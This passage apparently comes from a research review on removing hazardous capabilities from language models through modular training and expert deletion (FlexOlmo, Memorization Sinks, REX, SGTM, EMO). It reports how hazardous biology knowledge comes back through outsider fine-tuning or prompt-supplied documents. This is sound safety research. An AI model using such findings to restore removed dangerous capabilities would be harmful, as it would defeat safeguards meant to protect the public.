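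Removing a module doesn't always remove the ability it was trained for. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained separate modules on separate datasets, including one of news articles. Removing the news module lowered the model's score for writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. But the public model they started from, whose training data left out news, already scored 76.0 on that test, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Removing the module guarantees that the news articles no longer influence the model, which is untraining, but most of the ability to write news came from other data.

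*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to repeated passages by reserving neurons for them. It reports that a model trained this way did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. Removing the reserved neurons raised its error on the repeated stories from almost zero to roughly two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods have to be in place when the model first learns the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that others had already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of their three models, the router picks 8 of 256.

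The REX method starts with a small map. In each layer, it counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous texts and for ordinary ones, and copies the eight experts with the largest difference. It then weakens the originals and trains the model further. During this training, hazardous texts can change only the copies, while ordinary texts cannot use the copies and change only the original experts. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and cleans up what is left with a short round of RMU.

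The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5. On the hazardous biology questions, guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| REX, copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |

Deleting the copies alone left much of the knowledge in place, because the weights outside them also held a lot of it. When Jin and colleagues put the copies back into the cleaned model, its score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the copies were enough to restore nearly all the knowledge.

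REX passed a random-site control in another model, Intern-S2. Deleting eight random experts per layer left the hazardous biology score almost unchanged at 78.9%, while deleting the eight copies lowered it to 64.3%. The MMLU score was the same after both deletions.

REX's main advantage is that the knowledge comes back more slowly. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding life-science material. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose back to 78.8% after RMU alone, but only to 42.8% with REX.

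That last figure depends on a step that only the developer can take. Jin and colleagues put the copies back before fine-tuning, so that the copies would absorb whatever the model relearned, and then deleted them again. An outsider who downloads the released model does not have the copies. In the test closest to that situation, the cleaned model was fine-tuned without them and reached 63.0% accuracy. That is well below 78.8%, but it is more than halfway back from 32.4% to the original score, even though the training data contained no biology. Someone who fine-tuned the model on virology papers would probably recover more.

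REX also caused more collateral loss than RMU. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decline. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while the two methods differed by only a point on all other subjects. The hazardous knowledge soon came back after RMU. REX removed it more durably, but also removed a good deal of the ordinary biology that RMU had spared. Perhaps hazardous knowledge and ordinary biology are hard to separate because much of what a model needs to answer the hazardous questions is ordinary biology.

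### Limits of choosing the site in advance

SGTM and GRAM require developers to choose the target capability before training starts. If developers discover a dangerous capability only after training, the model will have no part reserved for it that they can delete. REX loosens this requirement for mixture-of-experts models, but it needs further training and leaves some of the knowledge in the model.

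Another possibility is to train a model so that subjects separate without labels. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts, on the assumption that a document usually sticks to one subject. Groups of experts formed for subjects such as mathematics and code. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in a standard model. This shows that a few experts are enough for a subject, but to evaluate removal we would have to test whether the other 75% can still do the task without them.

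The models that Shilov and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues trained were too small to answer hazardous questions, so both groups measured prediction error instead. Roland and colleagues went up to 5 billion parameters, and removal still gave results close to those of filtering, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also don't know whether later stages, such as instruction training, would preserve the separation. Boglioni and colleagues used masked training in a model with 7 billion parameters, but only to plant personal data. The trends with size are mostly favourable, but they come from a narrow range, and leading models are far larger than any of these.

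Masks control which weights each text updates, but they don't stop a model from inferring dangerous knowledge from the general biology in the weights that remain after removal. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the tradeoff more efficient. Roland and colleagues also say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

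The experiments have mostly avoided this problem by choosing broad targets. SGTM removed biology as a whole, and the GRAM module held all of virology, including vaccine research. Neither experiment tried to remove the dangerous part of virology and keep the rest, which would require separate labels for the two.

Deletion also can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. Models trained on filtered data can use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM. The network can still read a technical document and apply it, because the developer wants to keep that general skill.
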